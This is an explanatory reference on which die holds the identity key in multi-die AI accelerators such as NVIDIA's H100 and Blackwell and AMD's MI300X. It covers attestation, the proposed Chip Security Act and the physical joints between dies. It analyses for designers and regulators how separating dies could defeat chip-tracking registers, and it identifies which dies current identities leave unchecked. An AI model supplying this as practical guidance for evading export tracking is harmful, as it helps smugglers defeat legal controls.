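# Which die should hold the identity in a multi-die AI accelerator

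## What a multi-die package is and what chip identity proves

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix multiplications used to train and run AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and AMD's Instinct line. For a long time, an accelerator had one large piece of logic silicon with memory beside it. Many current designs put several pieces of silicon in one housing and wire them together so closely that software can treat them as a single processor.

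Governments and manufacturers want to know where these processors end up. Many schemes for tracking them rely on a chip identity, a secret key in the hardware that lets a device prove over a network which device it is. These schemes generally assume one identity per package. When a package contains several dies, the designer has to choose which die holds the key, and that choice determines how much a verifier can conclude from a correct response.

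### The parts, from the board upward

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies and is the finished part that a manufacturer solders to a circuit board. The substrate, at the bottom of the package, is a small circuit board that connects the closely spaced contacts of the silicon to the more widely spaced contacts of the board below.

The substrate's wiring is too coarse to join a processor to its memory. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the packages discussed below has 1,024 data lines, and a package may have eight stacks. Manufacturers therefore add an interposer, a thin layer of much finer wiring on which dies sit side by side. An HBM stack consists of memory dies, usually eight or twelve, on top of an HBM base die that handles the traffic in and out.

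Logic dies come in several kinds. A compute die does the arithmetic. An I/O die holds the external links, the memory controllers and the management functions. A base die lies under compute dies and connects them. A "chiplet" is any die designed to work with others inside one package.

NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, is monolithic, meaning all its logic is on a single die. That die measures 814 square millimetres, and the lithography machines used for it can expose at most 858 at once, so NVIDIA had almost no room to enlarge it. The memory was already separate, with five working HBM stacks around the die in the common 80-gigabyte version.

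NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, places two compute dies of roughly that size side by side and joins them with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. Each die has its own memory controllers and outside links, so the package contains no separate I/O die.

AMD's MI300X, from 2023, stacks eight compute dies, called XCDs, on four larger logic dies, two on each. AMD calls the lower dies IODs in its product literature and AIDs, for active interposer dies, in its Linux driver. Each AID is both a base die and an I/O die, with memory controllers, cache and external links, and the XCDs reach memory only through the AIDs. Another interposer beneath the AIDs, with wiring but no logic, connects them to the HBM stacks. The related MI300A uses the same lower dies but has three CPU dies in place of two of the XCDs.

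| Package | Compute dies | Other logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 1 | none | 5 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2 | none | 8 |
| MI300X | 8 | 4 AIDs | 8 |

Product names hide these differences. NVIDIA sells Blackwell in a rack called NVL72, and the 72 counts packages. The company briefly tried the other convention. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) recounts how NVIDIA first presented the rack for its next generation, Rubin, as NVL144, after the number of GPU dies, and then went back to NVL72 to stay consistent with Blackwell. A register with one entry per package would hold 72 entries for such a rack, with 144 compute dies behind them. For a server with eight MI300X packages the figures are 8 and 64. (The name is a matter of marketing. Nobody should infer from it how many keys a package contains.)

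### Serial numbers, keys and fresh answers

A serial number names a part. Makers print it on the lid or store it where software can read it, and AMD also gives individual dies their own. Serial numbers are useful for inventory, but anyone who has read one can repeat it, so without a signature it doesn't prove the part's identity.

An identity key is better proof of identity because the chip never has to reveal it. The key is the private half of a pair of numbers. The chip uses it to produce signatures, and anyone can use the public half to check them but not to produce them. The factory can write the private key into fuses, which are microscopic links on the die that a current alters permanently. The die can also derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing variations into a fingerprint. In both cases, a block called the root of trust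 boots first, checks later firmware, and signs with the key without revealing it. A fused key belongs to one die, whatever package that die is in.

A verifier who receives only a public key can't tell whether it belongs to a genuine accelerator or was generated on someone's laptop. The maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Usually the maker signs device certificates with an intermediate key and certifies that key with a root key, forming a certificate chain. A verifier who trusts the root public key can check each signature in turn, down to the one on the device's certificate.

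What remains is to make sure that the answer is live. The verifier picks a random number $n$, called a nonce because it serves only once, and sends it to the device. The root of trust gathers measurements $m$, which are digests of the firmware now running, and returns them with the signature

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key},\; n \,\|\, m),$$

where the bars mean that the two items are joined end to end. The verifier checks $s$ against the public key in the certificate, follows the chain to the root, asks whether the maker has revoked any certificate along the way, and compares $m$ with the values the maker publishes for authentic firmware. A recording of last week's answer fails because it contains last week's nonce. In SPDM, the standard by which one hardware component authenticates another, the nonce is 32 bytes long, so the chance that a fresh one matches a given old one is 1 in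 $2^{256}$.

This exchange is called attestation. NVIDIA's Attestation Suite gives the verifier separate services that evaluate the evidence remotely, supply the reference measurements and report on revoked certificates.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Taken strictly, a correct answer establishes that some circuit with access to the private key signed the nonce after the verifier chose it, and that this circuit reported certain firmware. Whoever keeps a register of chips wants to conclude more, namely that the computing hardware in the register is still there behind the answer. That takes two further premises:

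1. **The key has stayed in its die.** Nobody has copied it out and installed it in something else.
2. **The die has stayed with its compute.** The silicon that signs is still joined to the compute dies that the register lists under its name.

Chip identity relies on the key staying in its die and on the circuit that signs being physically joined to the circuits that compute. The first premise is the traditional concern of hardware security, and it is as much of a problem for an H100 as for an MI300X. The second is a new concern with multi-die packages. In an H100, the signing circuit and the circuits that multiply matrices are parts of the same piece of silicon, so nobody can separate them and keep both working. Once the logic is on several dies, the second premise depends on solder, bonding and firmware, and somebody has to check that it holds.

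Attestation proves that a key is present, but it doesn't prove which silicon does the work unless the design ties the two together. NVIDIA's documentation describes GPU attestation as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This proof is meant for confidential computing, in which a customer about to send private data to a rented machine wants to rule out fake hardware or doctored firmware. That customer has little reason to care whether the second die in the package is the one that left the factory, as long as it is also genuine, but a register of chips depends on it being the original.

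The general problem is familiar to people who design chiplets. *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes the security products of the chip-design company Rambus, explains that designers can no longer assume the boundary of what they trust coincides with a single piece of silicon. It focuses mainly on the risk that someone in the supply chain inserts a counterfeit or malicious die. The threat to a register is different. The dies are all genuine, the person to guard against may well be the lawful owner of the package, and the harm comes when someone removes working dies and leaves their identity behind.

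Firmware could close the gap by having the root of trust check the identity of every neighbouring die and include the result in the measurements it signs. A correct answer would then cover those dies too. The word "attestation" on a data sheet isn't enough to show whether a product does this.

### The Chip Security Act

The most prominent plan to track AI chips is a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 in response to reports that export-controlled chips were reaching China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Its central provision, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that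 exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether they have been diverted.

The definition of that mechanism is broad. It takes in software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and it expressly includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. On Rehman's reading any one of about four options would satisfy the law, with Commerce making the choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. ("Attestation" in that list presumably means a company's declaration about its chips, which is a different thing from the cryptographic exchange above.)

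The Chip Security Act is close to passage but isn't law. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July 2026 that a move was under way to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed for the three bills, which include the Chip Security Act, and that the text of the defence package was still to come on 4 December.

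Whether the tracking would work has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November MIT Technology Review reported a different view from inside NVIDIA, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) retells. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and cosponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's people had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked. This is one politician's recollection, though a fairly specific one. It also concerns whether a GPU can signal its location when it comes online, and that ability is little evidence that the part sending the signal is still attached to the parts that compute.

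S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes Foster's idea as letting data centres verify the presence of chips through cryptographic challenges. A location check of this kind can work by timing. No signal travels faster than light, so if a correct answer arrives a time $t$ after the challenge was sent, the responder is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. For 10 milliseconds that is 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. This limits the distance to the circuit that holds the key. It limits the distance to the compute only if the two are in the same place, which the register has to assume. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in support of Foster's bill, points to demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s, where the assumption is safe because there is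 only one logic die. The demonstrations don't show that it holds for a Blackwell or an MI300X. Inspections have the same problem if the inspector counts packages and reads serial numbers off lids.

None of this means that smugglers are taking packages apart today. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Whole machines are easier to move as long as nobody checks on them. Separating dies would become attractive only once checks on whole chips worked, which is a reason to decide where to put the key before a register depends on it.

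### Two tests and a measure

Suppose that someone divides a registered package into two parts. Whether the register still means anything depends on two questions.

- **The answer test:** does the remaining part still answer as the registered device?
- **The compute test:** does the removed part still compute?

The "remaining" part is the one the verifier continues to challenge, regardless of which part physically moved. The removed part can "compute" if its silicon can do useful work once it has a new substrate, new memory and any companion dies it needs.

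A transplant succeeds if the removed part still computes and the remaining part still answers the verifier. The verifier then keeps receiving correct answers from the registered site while the compute runs somewhere else, and nothing in the evidence reveals the split. If the removed part computes but the remaining part no longer answers, somebody has gained an untracked processor, but the register shows that the device has gone silent and an inspector can go and ask about it. If the remaining part answers but the removed part is dead, the register overstates what is at the site, but a smuggler gains nothing. A designer can therefore defeat a transplant by making either the key or the compute useless once the two are separated.

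The tests apply to one separation at a time. To compare whole designs it helps to have a single figure, and coverage is the one this reference uses: the share of a package's compute dies whose replacement would change or break the identity evidence. For a package with $N$ compute dies,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of compute dies whose replacement shows in the evidence}}{N}.$$

The replacement in this definition is a working die of the same model, since a broken die or one of a different model might be detected for other reasons. The change must also be detectable from what a remote verifier receives, so a difference that only an X-ray of the package would reveal doesn't count.

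Suppose a package has two compute dies, with a key on one and no check on the other. Replacing the die with the key makes the package answer as a different device or stop answering, but replacing the other die changes nothing, so coverage is 1 of 2. If the key were instead on a separate I/O die that did not check the compute dies, coverage would be 0 of 2, however well the I/O die protected the key. If that I/O die checked both compute dies and signed only when it recognized both, coverage would be 2 of 2. The key's location therefore does not determine coverage by itself, but it limits the coverage possible without extra mechanisms.

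Coverage measures how many dies the identity reaches, but not how hard it would be to replace one. A package with low coverage may still be safe in practice if its joints can't be undone without ruining the silicon.

The H100 is the simple case because it has one compute die, and NVIDIA fuses the identity key into that die. Replacing the die also replaces the key, so coverage is 1 of 1. The answer test gives the same result, because removing the die leaves only memory and wiring, which can't sign anything. An H100 can still cross a border in one piece, but its identity crosses with it, so a location check measures where the compute die is.

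## Find out which die answers today

An H100 has a single logic die, so its key can only be there. When a package has several dies, makers rarely publish which one holds the key. An auditor, meaning anyone who judges a shipping product from the outside, can use four kinds of evidence to find out.

A vendor could settle the matter, since it knows which die has the fuses, but in practice vendors write only about "the GPU". Driver code is more exact, because engineers at NVIDIA and AMD write much of the Linux driver code for their own chips, and code that misreads the hardware tends to fail. But a driver deals only with what the chip exposes to the host computer. Reverse engineering, in which outsiders work out a closed system from its inputs and outputs, can check a vendor's claims. It usually doesn't reveal what is inside the silicon either, and any other evidence supports only an inference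 about which die holds the identity.

Below, "strong" evidence means that independent kinds of evidence agree or that the code itself implements the behavior in question. One clear vendor statement is "moderate" evidence, and inference without a supporting document is "weak".

### NVIDIA's keys on the H100

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of NVIDIA's identity keys. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to work it out themselves because the GPU's firmware is closed and NVIDIA publishes only overviews. They added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, loaded modified libraries in front of the closed parts, captured the certificates and reports passing through, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. For the tests, they assigned one of their server's eight H100s to a protected virtual machine,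 and they did not test a Blackwell.

The hierarchy begins with the Device Identity Key. NVIDIA burns it into fuses while making the silicon, and it never changes. The GPU doesn't sign attestation reports with this key. At start-up it combines a fused secret $u$ with measurements $h$ of its firmware, and from the two it derives a second key pair, the Attestation Key:

$$\text{Attestation Key} = F(u, h).$$

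The private Attestation Key signs the reports, and the private Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the public Attestation Key. Changing the measured firmware changes $h$ and therefore produces a new Attestation Key, but the Device Identity Key stays the same. A register of chips should therefore store the public Device Identity Key. If it stored the Attestation Key instead, the stored key might no longer match the device after an ordinary firmware update.

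A verifier follows five certificates from the report up to NVIDIA's root:

| Certificate | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | the GPU's Device Identity Key | the GPU |
| Device Identity | NVIDIA's Provisioner key | the GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's Model key | the driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's Root key | the driver |
| Root | itself | the driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

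The substitution in the last row matters because the driver runs on a machine that the verifier may not trust. A compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a false chain beneath it. After substituting its own root, the verifier checks the chain and its revocation status before requesting the report. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration, and a separate block with the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to look up the right reference values.

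Only the Attestation and Device Identity certificates belong to the individual GPU. They certify a "GPU", which effectively identifies the die on an H100 because it has only one logic die. NVIDIA's statements, its patents and the captured certificates all place the key in the GPU's own silicon, which is strong evidence that it is on that die.

### Three candidates for the block that signs

It is less clear which part of that die does the signing. Three small processors on the H100 are candidates. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and handles the SPDM exchange with the driver. SEC2, the "secure processor", decrypts and verifies data from the host.

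The disagreement already appears in an earlier version of the work, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. NVIDIA's patents assign the attestation report to SEC2 and give SEC2 sole access to the Device Identity Key, but a presentation by NVIDIA's engineers assigned the report to FSP. A third version comes from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* There, a respondent whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer said that GSP has an attestation partition that signs the message. The certificates that Gu and colleagues captured give the GSP account some support, since the Device Identity certificate corresponds to GSP's boot code, which NVIDIA fixed in the silicon.

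Patents are the least reliable guide of the three. Companies write them to cover many possible products, and NVIDIA doesn't have to build the one described. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved functions from one block to another as the architecture developed. They point out that this doesn't affect security, because all of these blocks are inside the trusted boundary.

Whether FSP, GSP or SEC2 signs makes no difference to a register either. According to the forum respondent, all three are on the H100 chip, so the signer is on the die that computes.

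That reasoning depends on there being one die. In a package with two, FSP could in principle be active on one die and GSP on the other, and it would then matter which of them signs. An auditor also can't assume that the roles stay the same from chip to chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, FSP handles the entire secure boot of Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell GPUs, without SEC2. Yet Gu and colleagues found code in another NVIDIA driver that lets SEC2 start GSP from Blackwell onward. A customer's fault report, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, supports their finding for at least one chip. The GB10 is the Blackwell-family processor in a small desktop machine, and the log in the report shows that a SEC2 secure-boot stage timed out. Probably the kernel documentation is right about the larger chips that its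 driver supports, and the GB10 works differently. All of this evidence concerns booting, though, and a block that plays no part in booting can still sign reports later.

### Keys on the circuit board

The keys discussed so far are all inside the package. Many server boards also have an external root of trust, a separate security chip with its own identity key. NVIDIA calls the root of trust inside the GPU an internal root of trust, and on Hopper and Blackwell this is FSP.

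The external chip that Gu and colleagues describe, drawing on the same forum thread, is Microchip's CEC1736. On boards that have one, it starts before the GPU and checks FSP's firmware, which FSP's own boot code then checks again. It also controls the flash memory that stores this firmware. The respondent in the thread considered it "more fundamental / rooty" than FSP because it comes up first and starts everything else. It can also answer challenges itself, over a management channel that bypasses the host, and attest to its own state and the contents of the flash.

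The external chip's key can fairly be called "more fundamental" for checking firmware, but that would be a bad reason to choose it for tracking accelerators. If a register of accelerators used the external chip's identity and someone moved the GPU package to another board, the package would still compute. The old board would presumably still respond to attestation requests, since the external chip attests to itself and to flash on the same board, so the register would miss the move even though nobody had separated any dies. Unless the external chip also checks the package's own key, it covers 0 of 1 compute dies in an H100 and 0 of 2 in a Blackwell.

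A component's name in an attestation interface may not show which chip signs the answer. NVIDIA's description of the switch tray in a GB200 rack gives an example. The tray contains no accelerators, only supporting parts and the NVSwitch chips that route traffic between accelerators. Depending on the part, the identity key is in an external root of trust, an internal one, or a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip for computers. The tray's management interface lists five components that can answer a challenge. All five are external roots of trust, and two have names such as "ERoT_NVSwitch_0". An answer from that address describes the NVSwitch's firmware, but the security chip that guards the firmware signs it. An auditor has to check the certificate to find out which chip's key signed the answer.

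NVIDIA's hardware also has readable numbers, which an inventory may mistake for identities. The manual for NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, distinguishes three of them:

- **Board serial number:** the number printed on the board. Several GPUs on one board may share it.
- **GPU UUID:** an unchanging identifier, unique to one GPU, that appears on no physical label.
- **GPU PDI (Per Device Identifier):** a 64-bit number that is also unique to one GPU.

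The driver displays all three identifiers without a signature, and none of them refers to a die. An inspector who reads labels gets only the first identifier, which refers to a board.

### What is public about Blackwell

NVIDIA's clearest statement about Blackwell is in a post on its developer site, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which covers the B200 and B300. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the GPU at manufacture, and the chip never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The post describes one key per GPU and doesn't mention that the GPU has two dies.

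The two compute dies are NVIDIA's only logic silicon in a B200 package, so a key fused in the GPU's silicon must be on one or both of them. Replacing a die that holds the key used to answer would change the answer. Coverage is therefore at least 1 of 2 dies, which is better than a key on the board would give. It is still unclear whether the other die is also covered.

The attestation evidence contains no sign of a second die. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is identical to Hopper's, including the software calls, the verification steps, and the structure and content of the claims. A claim is one line of the verifier's result, such as whether secure boot is on. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists one hardware model and one "Universal Entity Id" among the claims. Hopper's claims describe a GPU with a single logic die, so if Blackwell's claims are the same,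 they have no line for a second one.

Could the second die's identity be somewhere among the 64 measurement records? In an ordinary check it could not do any work there. The verifier compares the records with reference values that it looks up by driver and firmware version, so every GPU with the same versions has to match the same values. A hash of something unique to one die would match on that GPU at most and fail on all the others. NVIDIA could put such a hash in a record that the reference files leave unchecked, but then the standard verifier would pay no attention to it. (This assumes that Blackwell's reports follow the format that Gu and colleagues captured on the H100, as NVIDIA's statement about identical steps suggests.)

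The driver code supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA's new Linux GPU driver (NVIDIA, 2026) defines how the host communicates with FSP. One function reads FSP's boot status and another returns the boot protocol version. Neither takes a die number, so the host treats the package as having one FSP. A second FSP could still be running without the driver accessing it directly.

The driver developer Hubbard (2026) notes in *Select FSP Chain of Trust version* that Hopper uses version 1 of the boot protocol and Blackwell uses version 2. The second die is unlikely to be the reason, because the change applies to Blackwell in general, including the GB202, a consumer chip with only one die.

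Outside work on Blackwell also treats the GPU as the unit of attestation. Intel (2026) runs a verification service that supports single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and B200, where "multi-GPU" means several packages. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the B300 in confidential computing, lists what a customer can check: the evidence from the CPU, the GPU's security mode and readiness, and the health of the links between GPUs. The customer can't yet tie the routing tables of the switches between GPUs to the signed evidence. Attestation therefore only partly covers the connections between packages, and the customer has no way to check the connection inside a package.

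TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) examines a package taken from a Supermicro server and confirms that it holds two GPU dies. A companion summary, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, names only one die design, GB102-A01. It mistakenly credits that die with 208 billion transistors, which is NVIDIA's figure for the two dies together. If both dies are copies of one design, each presumably has its own FSP and its own fuses, and NVIDIA decides in the factory or in firmware which die answers for the package. This is a weak inference from a name, and the public summary doesn't locate a security block on either die.

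None of these sources describes a per-die identity in Blackwell, and none rules one out. The places where one could still turn up are the full source of NVIDIA's older open kernel modules and its engineers' recorded talks. At least three arrangements fit everything above:

- One die has the answering key, and nothing checks the other die. Coverage is 1 of 2.
- Both dies have fused keys, but only one of them ever answers, again without a check. Coverage is still 1 of 2.
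- The answering die checks its neighbour at start-up and refuses to continue if it finds a stranger. Coverage is 2 of 2, and while the check succeeds it leaves no trace in the evidence.

Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a register should assume that only one of the two dies answers. NVIDIA could settle this by saying what in the attestation evidence would be different if the factory had built the same package with a different second die. A statement that the GPU has a hardware root of trust would not answer that question.

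There may also be a way to find out without the maker's help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies individual GPUs by small timing differences in their memory systems, with no vendor key. These measurements come from the circuits doing the work, so they might distinguish one compute die from another. However, the method was tested on a consumer Blackwell card with one die, and it may not carry over to a B200.

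### AMD's die serial numbers

AMD's public Linux driver shows an identifier for every logic die, but it is hard to find out what AMD's attestation signs.

Most of the evidence comes from three changes to the driver by Lijo Lazar, an engineer at AMD. One of them, *drm/amdgpu: Add helpers to set/get unique ids*, creates a table in the driver's memory. Its three rows, for XCDs, AIDs and the "SOC" (system on chip, here the whole package), can each hold eight 64-bit numbers. The driver sets up the table only for parts with more than one AID. An MI300X would fill 13 of the 24 places, with eight for the XCDs, four for the AIDs and one for the package.

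The numbers arrive through a second change, *drm/amd/pm: Add unique ids for SMUv13.0.6 SOCs*. The SMU is the system management unit, a controller on the chip that looks after power and reports on the hardware, and version 13.0.6 belongs to the MI300 generation. The code works in this order:

1. The driver obtains a table of readings from the management firmware. The table includes a list of AID serial numbers and a list of XCD serial numbers.
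2. It takes entry 0 of the AID list, the serial number of the first AID, and keeps it as the part's public serial number.
3. It stores that same number as the identifier of the SOC.
4. It goes through the AID list and stores each number under its own AID.
5. It does the same for the XCDs.

A third change, *drm/amd/pm: Add unique ids for SMUv13.0.12 SOCs*, does the same for the MI350 generation, whose packages have eight XCDs on two AIDs. A comment in the code reads "use AID0 serial number by default".

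The driver therefore identifies the whole package by the serial number of one of its lower dies, AID 0. Replacing that die would change the package's identity, but replacing any of the eight XCDs would not. A register that listed MI300X packages by SOC number would cover none of the eight XCDs.

The same table also holds the numbers of all eight XCDs. If the register recorded them too, it could detect the replacement of any XCD, but only if the host is honest. The firmware reports the numbers without a signature, and the driver keeps them in ordinary memory. If some code overwrites a number, Lazar's function logs a warning but stores the new number anyway. The machine's owner controls the driver and can keep reporting the original numbers after replacing an XCD. XCD numbers are useful for finding a faulty part or for an inventory in which everyone cooperates, but they can't support a register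 that has to guard against the owner.

The code clearly shows that each XCD and AID has a serial number and that the firmware can collect them all, so AMD wouldn't have to invent per-die identifiers to sign them.

Linux also exposes two other numbers for AMD's cards, "serial_number" and "unique_id". According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, "serial_number" comes from a record about the replaceable unit, so it corresponds to NVIDIA's board serial. "unique_id" identifies the GPU and stays the same when the GPU moves to another machine. Lazar made "unique_id" available for the MI300's generation of graphics core in a separate change. Its value is probably AID 0's serial number again, given how the driver treats that die elsewhere.

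An auditor also shouldn't infer much from the number of GPUs the software lists. AMD (2024) explained in a Hot Chips talk that the XCDs of an MI300X normally appear as one processor, but that an operator can divide the package into as many partitions as it has XCDs. So the same hardware can appear as one GPU or as eight, with no change to any key or fuse.

### What AMD's attestation signs

In its 2025 datasheet for the MI350X, AMD promises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" that verifies the GPU's authenticity. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is an industry standard for deriving keys from a secret in the device and a measurement of its first firmware, much as the H100 derives its Attestation Key. A device that follows DICE can sign with these keys, so AMD is claiming that the MI350X can do more than report a serial number.

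The datasheet doesn't specify the die, however, and "platform-level" could refer to the accelerator package, the module that carries it, or the server. AMD (2026) repeats the phrase for the MI350P card without adding detail. At the launch of the MI400 series, AMD (2026) mentioned secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs, and hardware-based protections, but again didn't name a die. For its EPYC server CPUs, by contrast, AMD runs a public service that supplies a certificate for each physical chip's attestation key, according to the IETF's page on the *AMD Key Distribution Service*. There is no sign of a similar service for Instinct accelerators.

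The best guess is that AID 0 signs, but the evidence is weak. The AIDs are the I/O dies and hold the management functions, and the driver already uses AID 0 to represent the package. A key on AID 0 that signed without checking the XCDs would cover none of the eight, and neither would a key on the surrounding module.

AMD's provenance service, described in *Why Device Provenance Matters*, supplies a signed hardware bill of materials for a given device, looked up by an identifier such as its Public Serial Number. The record can include the factory, production lot, wafer and a die's position on that wafer. AMD's signature shows that the company issued the record and that nobody has altered it since.

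This signed statement about the device would be valuable to a register, but the device did not sign it. Anyone who has the serial number could present the same record for a package whose dies have changed since it left the factory. The driver's field is called PublicSerialNumber, so the service and the driver probably use the same number, though neither source confirms this. If they do, and if the record for a package lists each of its XCDs, a verifier could already get a trustworthy list of what should be in the package, but not a trustworthy report of what is in it now.

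### Where the identity sits, by product

The table lists both keys and serial numbers because registers use both. The grade rates the placement in the second column, not how hard the identifier is to forge.

| Product | Die | Type of identifier | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | the only logic die | fused Device Identity Key, with a derived Attestation Key that signs | strong: reverse engineering by Gu and colleagues, in line with vendor statements |
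| H100 boards with an external root of trust | none in the package; a separate chip on the board | key that signs for itself and the flash | moderate: one NVIDIA engineer's forum answer, on which Gu and colleagues also rely |
| B200 and B300 | one or both compute dies | fused key that signs | moderate that it is in the GPU's silicon, from NVIDIA; no evidence on which die |
| H100, B200 and B300 | none; the board | board serial number, unsigned | moderate: NVIDIA's manual |
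| H100, B200 and B300 | not named; "the GPU" | UUID and PDI, unsigned when read through the driver | moderate that they belong to the GPU; no evidence on which die of a Blackwell |
| MI300 and MI350 generations | AID 0 | serial number for the whole package, unsigned | strong: driver code by Lazar |
| MI300 and MI350 generations | each AID and each XCD | one serial number per die, unsigned | strong: the same driver code |
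| MI350X | not named; perhaps AID 0 | DICE identity that signs | moderate that it exists, from AMD; weak on the die |

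## Judge which parts can be separated, and at which stage

If one die provides the identity evidence for a whole Blackwell, or AID 0 does for a whole MI300X, someone could in principle replace the other dies without changing that evidence. Whether this is practical depends on the joints that hold the dies, and even more on when the replacement happens, because a die that hasn't been packaged yet doesn't have to be removed.

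### The joints, from weakest to strongest

An accelerator contains up to four kinds of joint. A useful first measure of each is its pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring contacts. A square grid with a pitch of $p$ micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) has $(1000/p)^2$ contacts per square millimetre, so halving the pitch quadruples the number of contacts a replacement part must meet.

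| Joint | Typical pitch (µm) | Contacts per mm² | Material | Rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package to board | 800–1,000 | 1–1.6 | solder balls | routine |
| Interposer to substrate | 100–200 | 25–100 | solder bumps in epoxy | difficult |
| Die to interposer | 25–50 | 400–1,600 | microbumps in epoxy, with moulding around the dies | very difficult, with a high risk to the silicon |
| Die on die, as in AMD's stacks | about 9 | about 12,000 | copper fused to copper | no practical method |

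Solder balls hold the package to its board, and repair shops routinely replace such packages. Often the solder can stay intact, because many accelerators come on a small board of their own that plugs into the server. Gu and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can detach, reattach and remove whole GPUs. But any key in the package's silicon moves with it, so moving the package to another board works only against a register that relies on the board's own key or serial number.

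The interposer is attached to the substrate by small solder bumps, and manufacturers fill the gap around them with an epoxy called underfill. Without it, the bumps would soon crack, because silicon and substrate expand by different amounts as they warm up. Reheating melts the solder but not ordinary epoxy, so separating the interposer from the substrate strains the silicon. Chemists have developed underfills that soften for repair, mostly for smaller parts. If someone did break this joint, the interposer would usually come off with every die still attached, so the key would stay with its compute dies.

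Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese accelerator with two compute dies, may be an exception. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relays a report that it has two silicon interposers connected through an organic substrate. The claim is third-hand, but if it is right, the two compute dies are connected only through the coarser joint at the substrate, and someone could separate them without disturbing a microbump. A designer therefore has to check which joint connects two dies, even when they share a package.

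In a Blackwell it is the microbump joint. *Know Time to Die* (Deric and Holcomb, 2022) gives a microbump pitch of 25 to 50 micrometres for chiplets on a silicon interposer, with 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre of die edge. At that pitch, an 800-square-millimetre die with bumps across its whole underside would have 320,000 to 1.28 million bumps. Underfill surrounds these bumps too, and a hard moulding compound encloses the sides of the dies. A die removed from the package would need nearly all its signal contacts intact to work again. Deric and Holcomb list die-swapping among the threats to chiplet systems and built a timing fingerprint that should reveal it, but they measured intact packages and didn't swap a die.

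AMD bonds each XCD directly to the AID below it, without solder. Both dies have flat, glassy faces with copper pads set into them. The glass surfaces stick when they touch, and heat then expands the copper until the facing pads fuse. This leaves no gap between the dies, and copper melts at 1,085 °C, far hotter than the transistors could survive, so the dies cannot practically be separated.

An MI300X would therefore be easier to separate into quarters than into single XCDs, since each AID sits on microbumps and carries two XCDs. If AID 0 holds the key, the copper bond keeps two of the eight XCDs with it, while the path from the key to the other six runs through microbumps. Coverage is still 0 of 8, because AMD's bond doesn't stop anyone from putting different XCDs on AID 0 when the part is first assembled.

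### Why makers avoid rework

Makers' own habits suggest how hard it is to replace a die. An MI300X contains 20 pieces that all have to work, namely eight XCDs, four AIDs and eight HBM stacks. If each piece independently had a 99% chance of being good and surviving assembly, the share of good packages would be

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

and almost a fifth of the packages would fail, most of them because of a single piece. If replacing that piece were easy, makers would do it. Instead they test dies before assembly and try to use only what the industry calls known good dies. Some designs can also switch off a faulty part and leave it in place.

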